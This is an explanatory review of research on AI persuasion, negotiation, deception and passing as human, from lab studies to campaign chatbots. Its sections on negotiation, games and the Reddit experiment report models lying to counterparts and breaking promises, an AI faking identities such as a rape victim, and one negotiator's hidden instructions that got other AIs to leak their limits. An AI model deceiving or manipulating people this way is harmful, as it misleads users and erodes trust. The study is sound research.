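These figures count people who took the persuader's side, so someone who moves from neutral to slight agreement counts as much as someone who moves to strong agreement. The figures therefore can't be compared with average shifts on a scale from 0 to 100.

On immigration, the four models averaged 20.3 points against 13.5 for the video. The minimum-wage video failed to load, so Chen and colleagues used an adjusted figure from an earlier study. In both cases, the exposures were very unequal. The video lasted 30 to 60 seconds, enough for perhaps 150 spoken words at most, while a typical chat ran to seven turns and 614 words from the model. We therefore can't tell from this comparison which persuader is more skilled, though it would be useful to a campaign choosing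 between a chatbot and an advertisement.

Claude models came first on both issues in both experiments. Grok 4 came last or next to last, even though it had scored 50.7% on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge and reasoning in many fields. That was about twice the score of OpenAI's o3, released three months earlier. In August, Grok 4 was about as persuasive as GPT-4.1, an older model, so a high exam score doesn't guarantee an advantage in persuasion.

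The models' ranking also depends on the prompt. In November, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model when told simply to persuade, at 20.4 points. With the information prompt that had worked best in the 2025 study, it fell to 11.0, although its general capability was the same. Under the information prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 17.4 points to 20.3 and Grok 4 from 10.4 to 13.7.

To find out why, Chen and colleagues had another model rate the conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Suggesting a concrete action, such as signing a petition, was most strongly linked to attitude change, and GPT-5 did this unusually often under the plain prompt. Citing sources and numbers had no detectable link to attitude change. But a chatbot may suggest a petition because the person has already changed their mind, so the suggestion may be a result of persuasion rather than a cause.

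### Whether general capability drives the gains

Chen and colleagues conclude that recent gains in general capability have made models substantially more persuasive. An earlier study in a similar setting found no significant difference in persuasiveness between Claude 3.5 and humans, whereas all four models in August 2025 beat the human videos. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also reports that models have become more persuasive.

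Both experiments included Grok 4, so it can serve as a rough baseline for the other models. On the minimum wage, Claude's effect was 1.25 times Grok's in August and 1.56 times in November. The ratio rose from 0.92 to 1.36 for GPT and from 1.11 to 1.27 for Gemini. The ratios on immigration also rose. This fits the idea that newer models persuade better, but the margins of error are wide. All the November ratios also use the same Grok results, so a chance dip in those results could explain the whole pattern.

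Even a real improvement over time could have causes other than general capability. The companies change their post-training with each release, and the two versions of GPT-4o show how much that can matter. The models also wrote more per chat, typically 757 words in November, up from 614 in August. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, limiting the length and speed of the AI's replies cut its effect by 4.2 points, about the size of many gaps between models here.

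Models also differ in their willingness to persuade. This can't explain Chen and colleagues' rankings, because a model refused in only one of their conversations. But it matters a great deal for harmful topics. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs’ Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that recent GPT and Claude models almost never agreed to argue for extreme positions, while Gemini 3 Pro agreed to nearly every request.

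### Persuasion plotted against a capability score

In *LLM Persuasion Is in the Eye of the Evaluation*, Dementaviciute, Vaitonyte and De Bie (2026) come closest to plotting persuasion directly against general capability. They ran nine automated persuasion tests on 15 models, from a 3-billion-parameter Llama to Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored each model's general capability with one test of knowledge and reasoning and another of following instructions. Eight of the persuasion tests gave reliable results.

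| Task | Rank correlation with capability |
|---|---|
| Move a simulated listener towards an opinion | 0.90 |
| Justify a choice of argument better than GPT-4 did | 0.65 |
| Persuade a simulated person to eat less meat | 0.63 |
| Rewrite a text to make it more persuasive | 0.58 |
| Get a listener to say a secret word without noticing | 0.58 |
| Talk a reluctant listener into a harmless request | 0.50 |
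| Play a con artist and get a listener to donate | −0.04 |
| Convince a listener of a false claim | −0.57 |

With only 15 models, chance could easily produce the correlation of −0.04 and might produce the one of 0.50. The negative correlation for false claims is probably real, but it seems to reflect less willingness to mislead rather than less ability. GPT-5.6 Sol corrected the false claim in 64% of its attempts. When it argued for the claim, it succeeded 91% of the time, compared with 63% for the median model. Safety training can therefore hide an ability to mislead that has grown along with a model's other abilities.

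The positive correlations mostly reflect the difference between weak and strong models. The smallest models tended to rank near the bottom in each test, but the average correlation between the tests' rankings of the five most advanced models was 0.00. This resembles the 2024 finding that basic competence explained most of the advantage of size. Also, the listener in most of the tests was GPT-4.1 mini, which may be persuaded by different arguments than people are.

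### A comparison that would separate the causes

The identically trained models in the 2025 study come closest to isolating capability in an experiment on people. But those models are now old, and the researchers didn't hold the length of replies equal. A better experiment would compare recent models that differ widely in capability, and would:

- give them the same post-training, ideally starting from versions without safety training
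- fix the number of words per reply and the delay before it
- try several prompts on each model, so that one unsuitable prompt doesn't decide the ranking
- record refusals separately from failed attempts
- randomly assign people to models, and plot each model's effect on them against a broad capability score.

Researchers could also vary how long a single model reasons before it replies. More reasoning often improves performance on hard problems, and the model's training and knowledge would stay the same.

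If more capable models were still more persuasive when every model wrote the same amount, they would probably be choosing better arguments. If that advantage disappeared, it would have come mainly from saying more.

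## Negotiation, bluffing and deception

Negotiations and games of bluff test social skill against people who have aims of their own and something to lose, and they produce a score. A buyer who agrees to a higher price or a player who trusts the wrong ally ends up worse off, whereas someone who rates a policy from 0 to 100 loses nothing by changing their mind. The best models now bargain about as well as trained business students and can pass for human in short typed chats. But their success depends heavily on planning and on the instructions people give them, and there is little evidence so far that better reasoning makes them better liars.

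### How a scored negotiation works

Suppose a job candidate and an employer are negotiating salary and place of work. The candidate gets up to 40 points for a high salary and up to 60 for working at home. The employer gets up to 60 points for a low salary and up to 20 for having the candidate in the office. Each side knows only its own points. The candidate also has another offer worth 20 points, and the employer has another applicant worth 30, so neither should accept a deal worth less than its alternative.

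| Deal | Candidate's points | Employer's points | Gain over walking away (candidate + employer) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low salary, work at home | 60 | 60 | 40 + 30 = 70 |
| Middle salary, half the week at home | 50 | 40 | 30 + 10 = 40 |
| High salary, work in the office | 40 | 20 | The employer walks away |

Researchers call the combined gain the *pie*. Both sides do better if each gives way on the issue it cares about less. Splitting the difference on both issues looks fair, but it makes the pie 30 points smaller. Trading this way cuts the candidate's share of the pie from 75% to 57% but leaves the candidate 10 points better off.

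Negotiators therefore need both to increase the total value of a deal and to claim a good share of it. When they are haggling over price alone, only claiming a share matters.

### Bargaining against trained students

Early chatbots were poor negotiators. *Negotiating with LLMS* (2023) found that, as sellers, they sometimes raised their price for no reason.

In *PieArena*, Zhu, Cui and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-5 against students finishing a negotiation course at an elite American business school. In 68 negotiations over the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3% of the value being divided. In 40 negotiations over several terms of employment, the students took 53.8%, which is too close to half to show either side was better.

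This reverses the pattern among people, whose intelligence helped with multi-issue deals but not with haggling. However, GPT-5 was always the buyer in the property negotiations, which may have been the easier role. The students negotiating the job had also just been coached in how to trade one issue for another.

Zhu and colleagues also measured how much value negotiators created for the two sides combined. Two copies of GPT-5 achieved 96% of the maximum, compared with 87% for pairs of students. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, also a leading model at the time, achieved only 80%. This rose to 90% when extra software prompted Claude to track the other side's preferences and plan each round, so it seems to have had the ability but not used it unprompted.

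In *Counterparty Modeling is Not Strategy*, Cosentino, Shekkizhar and colleagues (2026) told models what the other side in a negotiation wanted. The models represented those preferences accurately in their reasoning, but they often made concessions without getting anything important in return, so the information didn't reliably bring them better deals.

### Stronger models in a real market

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) compared a stronger and a weaker model in a market for real goods. In December 2025, 69 of the company's employees had Claude trade personal belongings for them with other employees' Claudes. In two of the four versions of the market, Anthropic randomly gave each person either Claude Opus 4.5 or the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

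For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more than Haiku as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer. The median price was $12, so these differences are substantial. The people with the weaker model didn't seem to notice. They rated their deals just as fair, and of the 28 who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku had got them.

This supports the idea that bargaining improves with general capability, although both models came from one company and may also have differed in training. *LLM Rationalis?* (2025), however, compared people with four language models and found that better models did not negotiate better. In its price negotiations, people tended to settle near the middle of the possible range, while several models went straight to one end. But the models included small ones such as GPT-4.1-nano, so this is weak evidence about the best models of 2026.

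### Warmth and dominance

Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing AI Negotiations*, ran an MIT competition to find out which negotiating styles work for AI. They asked 253 people to write instructions for an AI negotiator, then matched every negotiator against every other. The negotiators bargained over the price of a chair, a rental contract and a job. All of them ran on the same model, GPT-4o-mini, so the competition compared instructions rather than levels of intelligence. The preprint covers about 120,000 negotiations, and MIT Sloan's *Even AI won’t tolerate a ruthless negotiator* (2026) reports more than 180,000 in the published version.

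Another model rated how strongly each set of instructions emphasised warmth (friendliness and empathy) and dominance (assertiveness and self-interest). Warm negotiators reached more deals and left a better impression on their counterparts. In the multi-issue negotiations, they earned fewer points per deal but more points overall. Dominant negotiators earned more points per deal but created less value for the two sides together.

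Warmth can help a negotiator score more because a failed negotiation earns nothing. Suppose a cold negotiator reaches a deal in half its negotiations and averages 60 points per deal, while a warm one reaches a deal in 80% and averages 45. The cold one earns 30 points per negotiation and the warm one earns 36. In the competition, other negotiators often walked away from an agent whose designer had told it to use "ruthless tactics". In *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*, Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side has alternatives so poor that it can't walk away.

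The overall winner analysed its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before each negotiation. It reached a deal 81% of the time and ranked in the 93rd percentile or higher for creating value, claiming value and leaving a good impression. The negotiator that claimed the most value instead sent disguised instructions that got other AIs to reveal their private limits. Its counterparts' ratings put it in the bottom 4%. A person would probably have seen through the trick, so success at manipulating AI doesn't necessarily carry over to manipulating people.

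### How people bargain with an AI

An AI may start at a disadvantage when it bargains with people who know it is an AI. Fu, Hanaki and Wang (2026), in *Do Humans Bargain Differently with AI?*, had 78 people in Osaka take turns with an opponent proposing how to divide 100 points. Their opening offers averaged 41.7 points to human opponents and 38.2 to GPT-5.4. But they accepted unequal opening offers from GPT-5.4 as often as from people, about 86% of the time. The acceptance rate for GPT-5.4's offers rose to 98% when its earnings could go to another participant.

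*The cost of being seen as AI in group bargaining* (Godazgar, Mutzner and Yasseri, 2026) reports a larger experiment in which 2,234 people bargained in groups of three. Every player was human, but the screen labelled some of them as AI to the others. In mixed groups, the players labelled as AI earned about 18% less, and the gap didn't clearly change over ten rounds. The label alone caused the gap, so a machine labelled as AI would have to bargain better than a person to earn as much.

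People may also refuse good advice from an AI. In *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026), groups of AI agents trading chips achieved 59.5% of the maximum possible gain, compared with 53.7% for groups of people. When people could use the same AI as an adviser, they often changed or ignored its proposals, and their groups did no better than groups without it.

### Cicero and Diplomacy

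In the board game Diplomacy, seven players compete for control of Europe. They negotiate in private and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. No player can easily win without allies, so winning seems to require both strategy and persuasion.

*Human-level play in the game of Diplomacy* (2022) introduced Cicero, a program from Meta. Over 40 games in an anonymous online league, Cicero scored more than twice the human average and ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than one game.

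Cicero divided the work between a planner and a language model. The planner used the board and the conversations to predict what the other players would do, then chose moves for Cicero and its potential partners. The language model turned this plan into messages. It had only 2.7 billion parameters and was trained on more than 40,000 human games, according to the online summary *human level full press diplomacy some bare facts*. Filters then removed messages with errors.

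*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) found that Cicero won most of its games mainly because it was a better strategist, and that it had not mastered communication or persuasion. A machine can therefore win a game about alliances with fairly ordinary social skill if it plans its moves well enough.

General-purpose models can now play Diplomacy without special training. In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had a range of models each play 20 games as France against six copies of a small model. The models' scores correlated at 0.65 with their ratings on Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by which answers users prefer.

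This link may again come mostly from strategy. OpenAI's o3 beat Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when players couldn't send messages. When they could, its lead was only 0.65 points, which could be due to chance. Duffy and colleagues suggest that o3's good relationships made it reluctant to attack its allies. All the opponents were AI, so the results don't show how well these models would win over human players.

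### Lying and catching lies

Duffy and colleagues also counted broken promises. Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35% of its promises and Kimi-K2 broke 51%. The rate had no clear link to model size. Some promises were probably broken through incompetence rather than deceit, because the count included failures to act and the models often gave orders that the rules didn't allow.

Games with hidden roles test deception more directly. In Werewolf, a few players are secretly werewolves, and the others try to identify and vote them out. *WOLF* (2025) had language models play 100 games. The werewolves made deceptive statements in 31% of their turns. When other players flagged a statement as deceptive, they were right 71–73% of the time. Their overall accuracy was only 52%, so they must have missed many lies.

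*WOLF* concludes that models are better at deceiving than at detecting deception. Part of the difference may come from the game, since a werewolf knows who everyone is and the villagers have to guess. But if the difference holds outside games, people couldn't rely on one AI to warn them that another was lying.

Skill at lying may not win games either. Milkowski (2026), in *Deception and Communication in Autonomous Multi-Agent Systems*, analysed 1,100 games of Among Us, in which hidden impostors try to eliminate a crew. The AI impostors were more often evasive than openly dishonest. They deceived more when other players put them under pressure, but this rarely helped them win. All the players were AIs, and text versions of the game leave out non-verbal deception, such as pretending to do a task (*Lies We Can See*, 2026).

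*PieArena* doesn't show that the most capable models lie most, which we would expect if better reasoning made models more deceptive. An AI judge found a lie rate of about 40% for Gemini 3 Pro and 34% for GPT-5.2, but only 11% for Grok 4, which also negotiated well. But when models negotiated with each other, those that lied more than their opponents tended to get a slightly larger share of the value being divided. The models often lied more when haggling over a single price, perhaps because claims about costs or rival offers are hard to check.

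However, lie rates measure how often a model lies, not how well, and safety training can hide the skill. None of these studies ran a proper test, which would mean instructing models of different abilities to tell people the same lies and recording how many people believed each model.

### Passing as a person

In 1950 the mathematician Alan Turing proposed testing whether machines could pass for human in a typed conversation. In *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, Jones and Bergen (2025) ran the test with 284 students and online workers. The judge chatted with a person and a machine at the same time for up to five minutes, then decided which was the person. Judges who couldn't tell the two apart would pick the machine half the time.

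| Machine | Judged to be the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with a persona | 73% |
| Llama 3.1 405B with a persona | 56% |
| Llama 3.1 405B without one | 38% |
| GPT-4.5 without one | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o without a persona | 21% |

The persona was a shy young person who used slang and knew internet culture. Without it, GPT-4.5 still had instructions to convince the judge that it was human, but it won only half as often. Jones and Bergen picked this persona after trying five prompts on seven models, so some of the social skill came from the people who designed the prompt. The model mattered too, since GPT-4.5 did much better than Llama with the same persona.

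Judges mostly made small talk and paid more attention to writing style than to knowledge or reasoning. When they decided a witness was human because the witness didn't know something, they tended to be right, so a model has to hide some of its intelligence to pass as human.

*Who are you?* (2026) notes that such results depend strongly on the prompt. It also describes a test in which more than 1.5 million players had two-minute chats with either a person or a bot, and recognised the bots only 60% of the time. But fooling a stranger for a few minutes is much easier than keeping up a false identity for months with someone who asks to meet.

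### Beyond the game

Players betrayed in a game of Diplomacy can't punish the winner after it ends, but partners in business and politics can remember a betrayal and refuse further deals. Suppose a firm would gain 10 points more by breaking an agreement than by keeping it, but would lose all future deals with that partner, worth 3 points each. If there is a 50% chance of another deal each time, the firm would lose one future deal on average, worth 3 points, so it gains overall by cheating. If the chance is 90%, it would lose nine on average, worth 27 points, which is more than it gains from breaking the agreement.

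Long relationships therefore favour different behaviour than single negotiations do. In *PieArena*, models that won a larger share of the gains tended to have worse reputations with an AI judge. Vaccaro and colleagues studied only single encounters and leave open whether warmth becomes more valuable when negotiators remember each other.

But partners can punish only the cheating they notice. Nobody cheated the employees in Project Deal, yet they couldn't tell that a weaker model had got them worse prices. An AI that always took slightly more than its share, without telling an obvious lie, might keep its partners for years.

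Outside games, negotiators are also not limited to a fixed set of moves. The candidate in the job example could ask for a better title, call a lawyer or go home and think about it. This freedom gives people more ways to protect themselves, but it also gives an intelligent negotiator more chances to find deals that nobody had considered. Scored tasks with a fixed list of issues could therefore underestimate both the advantage of a more intelligent machine and the defences it would meet.

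## How far people can be persuaded

A good argument still fails if the listener ignores or rejects it. Political scientists have found that most campaign messages hardly change how people vote, and some cognitive scientists think this is because people rarely believe things without a reason. Yet AI has changed opinions that many researchers thought were nearly fixed, at least among people who volunteered for a study. There is much less evidence that it influences people in ordinary life, although an undercover test on Reddit suggests it can.

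### Epistemic vigilance

In 2010 the cognitive scientist Dan Sperber and colleagues argued that human communication couldn't have lasted without epistemic vigilance. If listeners believed everything, speakers would gain by lying. Listeners would then do better to ignore what they heard, and nobody would have any reason to speak.

If a colleague tells you that the café downstairs has raised its prices, you believe her because this fits what you know about cafés. If she says the café is giving away cars, you don't believe her, because the claim clashes with too much else you believe. She could still convince you with good evidence, such as a photograph of the owner handing over the keys. You would also take her more seriously if she had never misled you and had nothing to gain.

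Hugo Mercier, who worked with Sperber on the 2010 paper, extended the argument in his 2020 book *Not Born Yesterday*. He thinks people are more often too stubborn than too gullible, and that propagandists and demagogues succeed mostly by telling people what they already wanted to hear.

If Mercier is right, persuasion works best when the message fits the listener's beliefs or comes with good reasons, and charm alone achieves little. A superhuman persuader would have to find better reasons than people can, or invent reasons that look as good.

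### Minimal effects

Experiments on political campaigns also find little or no effect on how people vote. In 2018 the political scientists Joshua Kalla and David Broockman combined 40 field experiments on campaign contact, such as canvassing, phone calls and mail, with nine of their own. Their best estimate of the effect on Americans' choice of candidate in general elections was zero. In 2020 Alexander Coppock, Seth Hill and Lynn Vavreck reported 59 experiments on political advertisements, with about 34,000 people. The average advertisement shifted vote choice by 0.7 percentage points, and the effect was small regardless of the message or who saw it.

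Political scientists call this pattern *minimal effects*. By the last weeks of a general election, voters have heard from both sides for months and know each candidate's party, so another leaflet adds almost nothing. Voters can sometimes be persuaded in other conditions. Kalla and Broockman found effects when campaigns contacted people long before election day, though these faded. Campaigns could also persuade people when the opposing candidate held an unusually unpopular position and the campaign worked hard to identify voters who would care.

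The same two researchers had already found a more striking exception in a Miami experiment published in 2016. A doorstep conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months.

### Conspiracy theories and candidates

In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand had 2,190 conspiracy believers discuss their theory with GPT-4 Turbo. Belief fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction was still there two months later. Conspiracy theories had seemed an especially hard case, because believers can dismiss contrary evidence as part of the plot.

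虎嗅网's *AI的说服靠的不是懂你，是把你淹没* (2026) mentions that flaws were found in the team's analysis, but the main result has since held up in new experiments. In the more recent of these, Costello and colleagues found that average belief fell from 80.5 to 65.9 on a 100-point scale, a drop of 18%. It fell by only 1.4 points in a control group who chatted about something else. Among people who had thought their theory more likely true than false, 23% ended up thinking it more likely false, compared with 1.5% of the control group.

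AI can also shift support for political candidates. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned people to chatbots that supported one of the leading candidates in an American, Canadian or Polish election. According to AEI's *AI chatbots are reshaping political persuasion*, about six minutes with a chatbot that favoured Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. This was roughly four times the average effect of advertisements from the 2016 and 2020 elections, and the effects in Canada and Poland were larger. A shift of this size would still leave most Trump voters supporting Trump.

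### Whether vigilance predicts these results

The results can fit the idea that people are hard to persuade, even though they seem to contradict it. Vigilant listeners are supposed to respond to good reasons, and the AI offered reasons. When Costello and colleagues stopped it from using facts and arguments, most of the effect disappeared.

The source seems to have mattered less. Telling people beforehand that the AI would try to change their minds didn't detectably weaken the effect, and neither did presenting the conversation as a debate. People who distrusted AI moved less, but even those well below average in trust moved about 11 points more than a control group. Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026) found that static articles reduced belief in false election rumours about as well as chatbots did, so the content probably matters more than talking to a machine.

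The results fit less well with Mercier's view of conspiracy theories. He and others have suggested that people hold such beliefs partly to signal loyalty to a group or to justify what they already want to do, and not mainly to find the truth. If so, evidence should make little difference. But belief fell even among the most convinced fifth of participants, and it fell by about 7 points, relative to the control group, among people whose friends and family mostly shared the theory.

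A more serious problem is that vigilance should also protect people from bad reasons. *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 3,996 Americans. Each discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with an AI that argued either for or against it. When the models were free to lie, the truth had no consistent advantage. People whose AI argued for the theory rated that AI as more informative, and trusted AI more afterwards, than people whose AI argued against the theory.

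This agrees with the contest against champion debaters, where listeners couldn't tell when the AI was wrong. It means that an AI can use people's respect for evidence to mislead them. But it doesn't show that people will believe anything, since all the participants were unsure to begin with and may have had little knowledge to check the claims against.

### Why invented evidence works

This may be partly because people judge a reason by how hard it would be to find if the conclusion were false. Suppose you think there is a 20% chance that a bridge is unsafe, and a stranger tells you that an inspection found cracks. You estimate that someone arguing that the bridge is unsafe could cite such a finding 90% of the time if it were unsafe, but only 30% of the time if it were safe. The finding is three times as likely in the first case, so it should triple your odds that the bridge is unsafe.

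| Independent findings you have heard | Odds that the bridge is unsafe | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 4 | 20% |
| 1 | 3 to 4 | 43% |
| 2 | 9 to 4 | 69% |
| 3 | 27 to 4 | 87% |

This reasoning is sensible for most human speakers. Few people can invent three detailed, consistent inspection reports during a conversation, and someone who tried would risk their reputation. But a language model instructed to argue that the bridge is unsafe can produce three plausible findings whether or not the bridge is safe. Its findings are equally likely in both cases, so they gave you no reason to move from 20%.

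If people are persuaded because they misjudge the source, a warning might help. Orchinik and Rand (2026), in *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, told some people that language models can be prompted to persuade and may present information selectively. Across two experiments with 3,208 Americans, the warning cut the average change in political views by 48% (95% confidence interval 37% to 60%). It didn't detectably reduce people's general trust in AI.

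In the conspiracy experiments, by contrast, disclosing the AI's aim made no detectable difference, but that comparison was too small to rule out a reduction of about half. The conspiracy believers also learned only that the AI wanted to persuade them, while Orchinik and Rand warned their participants that its evidence might be slanted. Those participants discussed political questions with reasonable arguments on both sides, and warnings may work differently for factual beliefs.

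A general warning could make people discount honest evidence along with invented evidence. In the bridge example, someone who treats every finding as worthless won't learn that the bridge is unsafe. Orchinik and Rand therefore want future work to make people more discerning, rather than more sceptical of everything.

The conspiracy study also found defences that didn't depend on a warning. Arguing against a theory produced large changes in belief more often than arguing for it did, and later corrections reversed the effect of the misleading conversations. Those conversations also had little effect on what people wrote in mock social media posts, perhaps because people are more careful about claims that could embarrass them in public.

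### Eight weeks of hidden persuasion

In nearly all these experiments, people had agreed to discuss the topic the AI was arguing about. An AI with an agenda would more often have to work its arguments into conversations about something else.

Kalla (2026) tested covert persuasion by chatbots on 3,160 people in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*. One group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. A second group used an ordinary chatbot, and a third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

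| Treatment | Shift in attitude | Equivalent on a yes-or-no policy question |
|---|---|---|
| Eight weeks of hidden persuasion | 0.034 standard deviations | 1 pp |
| One openly persuasive conversation | 0.36 standard deviations | 21 pp |

If attitudes follow a bell curve, the average person in the hidden-persuasion group ended up closer to the chatbot's position than about 51% of those who used an ordinary chatbot. After one open conversation, the figure was about 64%.

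Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracy, because chatbots can't force people into openly persuasive conversations. Kalla's study is the best evidence so far on hidden political persuasion by a chatbot, since people used the system for weeks instead of minutes. It also counts against the idea that a chatbot automatically gains influence over frequent users.

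But the result depends on both how persuasive the chatbot was and how often the policy came up. Someone who uses a chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets may go two months without mentioning economic policy. Even if hidden arguments worked as well as open ones, the result would look like this if about one person in ten had received a full persuasive conversation and the rest none. The open conversation also came at the end, so its effect had less time to fade.

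Instead of waiting for a policy to come up, a manipulative AI could steer the conversation towards it, although people might then notice and use a different chatbot. It could also target choices people care less about. 虎嗅网 describes a test in which an AI quietly recommended one of two books, and 68% of people chose the one it recommended. If half would otherwise have chosen each book, the recommendation added 18 percentage points. People have fewer reasons to resist a suggestion about a book than one about taxes, and they may well be right to take it.

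### Campaign chatbots in 2026

Before the American midterm elections of November 2026, some campaigns used AI chatbots to text voters. According to CBS News' *Campaign texts, now powered by AI* (2026), the campaigns supplied approved material and instructions, and the chatbots could hold thousands of conversations a day. Ace Parsi, a Democratic candidate in West Virginia, used them although he told CBS that he was "personally pretty against AI". He hoped the chatbots would make voters feel that someone was listening to them.

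In *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (2026), the economist Karthik Tadepalli cites the CBS report that 1.7% of voters replied to one campaign's texts. Of those who replied, 10–20% stayed engaged for an hour or more. At those rates, if the campaign texted a million voters, about 17,000 would reply and 1,700 to 3,400 would stay engaged that long.

Other attempts also had trouble getting people to respond. Wisconsin Public Radio's *Thousands of Wisconsin voters conversed with an AI chatbot* reports that an AI assistant texted more than 1.1 million voters during a 2026 race for the state's Supreme Court, and a little over 10,000 responded. 虎嗅网 reports that researchers at Yale showed 8,000 people on Facebook an advertisement offering a small payment to talk about politics with an AI, and only 73 of them got as far as two exchanges. In NPR's *Getting campaign text messages ahead of midterms?* (2026),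 a company that sells campaign texting put the reply rate higher, at 5–10%, but the company had an interest in making the technology look good.

A rough calculation shows how much the silence matters:

average effect on everyone contacted = share who take part × effect on them × share of the effect that lasts

Suppose that 1.7% of the people contacted take part, that the conversation shifts them by 13 points, and that 15% of the effect remains months later. The last two figures are from the contest between AI and the debaters. The average lasting effect on everyone contacted is then 0.017 × 13 × 0.15, or about 0.03 points. This result is only illustrative, because the figures come from different settings. But even if a machine permanently shifted everyone who took part by 50 points, the average shift among everyone contacted would be only 0.85 points.

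Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) separate whether people receive a message from whether they accept it in *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*. Simon cites their estimate that, including the cost of reaching people, AI persuasion costs $48–75 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for traditional methods. This saving is useful to a campaign but much smaller than one would expect from how cheaply AI writes text.

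Low reply rates are weak evidence about what a much more capable machine could do, because getting a reply takes social skill. The campaigns used many of their chatbots to find out what voters cared about, and only some to try to change anyone's mind. A better system might write a first message that far more people answered. But that message would compete with every other message on the voter's phone, and many people never answer political texts, regardless of the content.

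### The undercover test on Reddit

The strongest evidence that AI can persuade people outside paid studies comes from an experiment on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A team at the University of Zurich secretly posted AI comments there and could measure their success because posters publicly acknowledge comments that change their minds. The team abandoned the study after a backlash, and most researchers wouldn't be allowed to run one like it.

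Linch reports that the AI accounts did better than 98% of the forum's real users. When OpenAI had earlier asked contractors to rate written arguments of the same kind, GPT-4o ranked at only about the 78th percentile. Linch says the Zurich team used the same model, so it may have been considerably more persuasive on the forum than OpenAI's test suggested. But the two measures differ, because a contractor can rate an argument highly without changing their mind.

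The AI also lied about who it was, posing as a rape victim, as a trauma counsellor and as a black man who opposed Black Lives Matter. False identities like these could lead readers to trust it, because they give more weight to someone who speaks from experience and can't easily verify a stranger's life story. Linch thinks the deception makes the test more realistic, since anyone using AI for harmful persuasion would probably lie too.

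The test is still weak evidence about people who don't want to talk. Everyone who posts on r/ChangeMyView has asked for counterarguments and promised to give the replies at least some attention. Other users also vary a lot in how hard they try, so beating 98% of them isn't the same as beating professionals. Without a control group, nobody can convert the result into a persuasive effect to compare with those from other experiments.

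Even so, the Reddit test avoids one common objection to laboratory results, because the people who changed their minds were not paid to read the comments.

### Whether laboratory success carries over

Tadepalli argues that success in studies doesn't translate into persuasion in the real world. Participants volunteer their attention, read long messages and treat the AI as a trustworthy source, none of which a campaign can count on. He also thinks people who agree to take part probably don't hold their beliefs very strongly.

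The point about attention is convincing, and the reply rates support it, but the point about weak beliefs is less convincing. The conspiracy believers in the experiments by Costello and colleagues rated their belief at about 81 out of 100 beforehand, although they were unusual in being willing to discuss their theories with a chatbot.

Tadepalli also looks for signs of AI persuasion in the midterm results. Campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements, and Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. He argues that if the advertisements had worked, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted. Instead, the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

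This is fairly weak evidence. An advertisement with AI-generated pictures can be as short and generic as any other, so its failure shows little about AI in conversation. Polls can also be wrong for many reasons. If AI had won Republicans an extra half a point, a four-point error in the other direction would have hidden it.

Linch's doubts likewise rest on how little AI persuasion is visible in the world. Tadepalli asks whether anyone has seen an anonymous account change a person's mind with an obviously AI-written remark. But successful covert persuasion would be hard to see, and the bots that people easily recognise may be the bad ones. People on r/ChangeMyView changed their minds in response to an AI without knowing they were talking to one.

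The missing effects could also reflect how campaigns use the technology. People can tell at once why a political campaign is texting them, and they have learned to ignore such messages. Organisations often take years to find out what a new tool is good for. By late 2026, campaigns had had capable chatbots for only one or two election cycles, and many were using them to do their existing text canvassing more cheaply.

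Skeptics can fairly answer that this excuse can't be used forever. Campaigns badly want to win, have plenty of money and can copy what works for their rivals. If AI conversation is as powerful in the field as in the laboratory, one of them should soon find a way to use it. Several more elections without visible results would be much better evidence for Tadepalli's view than a single midterm.

### Fixed ceiling or limited methods

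Some researchers think people are already about as persuadable as they will ever be. According to 虎嗅网's summary of an article in *Science*, the sociologist Robb Willer points out that people have studied persuasion for thousands of years, and suspects that we are closer to the upper limit of persuasion than to the lower. On this view, AI might be 50% more persuasive than a good human and still make little practical difference.

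AI's win over the champion debaters is evidence that persuasion can go beyond what the best humans achieve, at least in typed conversation. Individuals can also change their views much more than the average. 虎嗅网 describes a 45-year-old British woman who rated her support for harsher penalties for peaceful protesters who block roads and energy sites at 0 out of 100. After arguing with Claude, she rated it at 84.7. Claude had made many inaccurate claims, and a rating given straight after a conversation may not last. But her case shows that a strong initial rating doesn't always mean a firmly held view.

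The experiments that found minimal effects tested leaflets, phone calls, short advertisements and brief visits from strangers, so they can't show the limit for methods that nobody has tried. Mercier's argument has a similar gap, because epistemic vigilance evolved to deal with human speakers and, as the bridge example shows, a sensible rule for judging people can fail with a machine.

People also acquire deep convictions from others. Someone born in Riyadh will probably grow up Muslim and someone born in Warsaw will probably grow up Catholic, though a leaflet is unlikely to convert either of them. Family, friends and institutions, which usually agree with one another, instil these beliefs over many years. The low limit on persuasion found in campaign research therefore applies to brief messages from outsiders, and there is no reason to think every kind of influence has the same limit.

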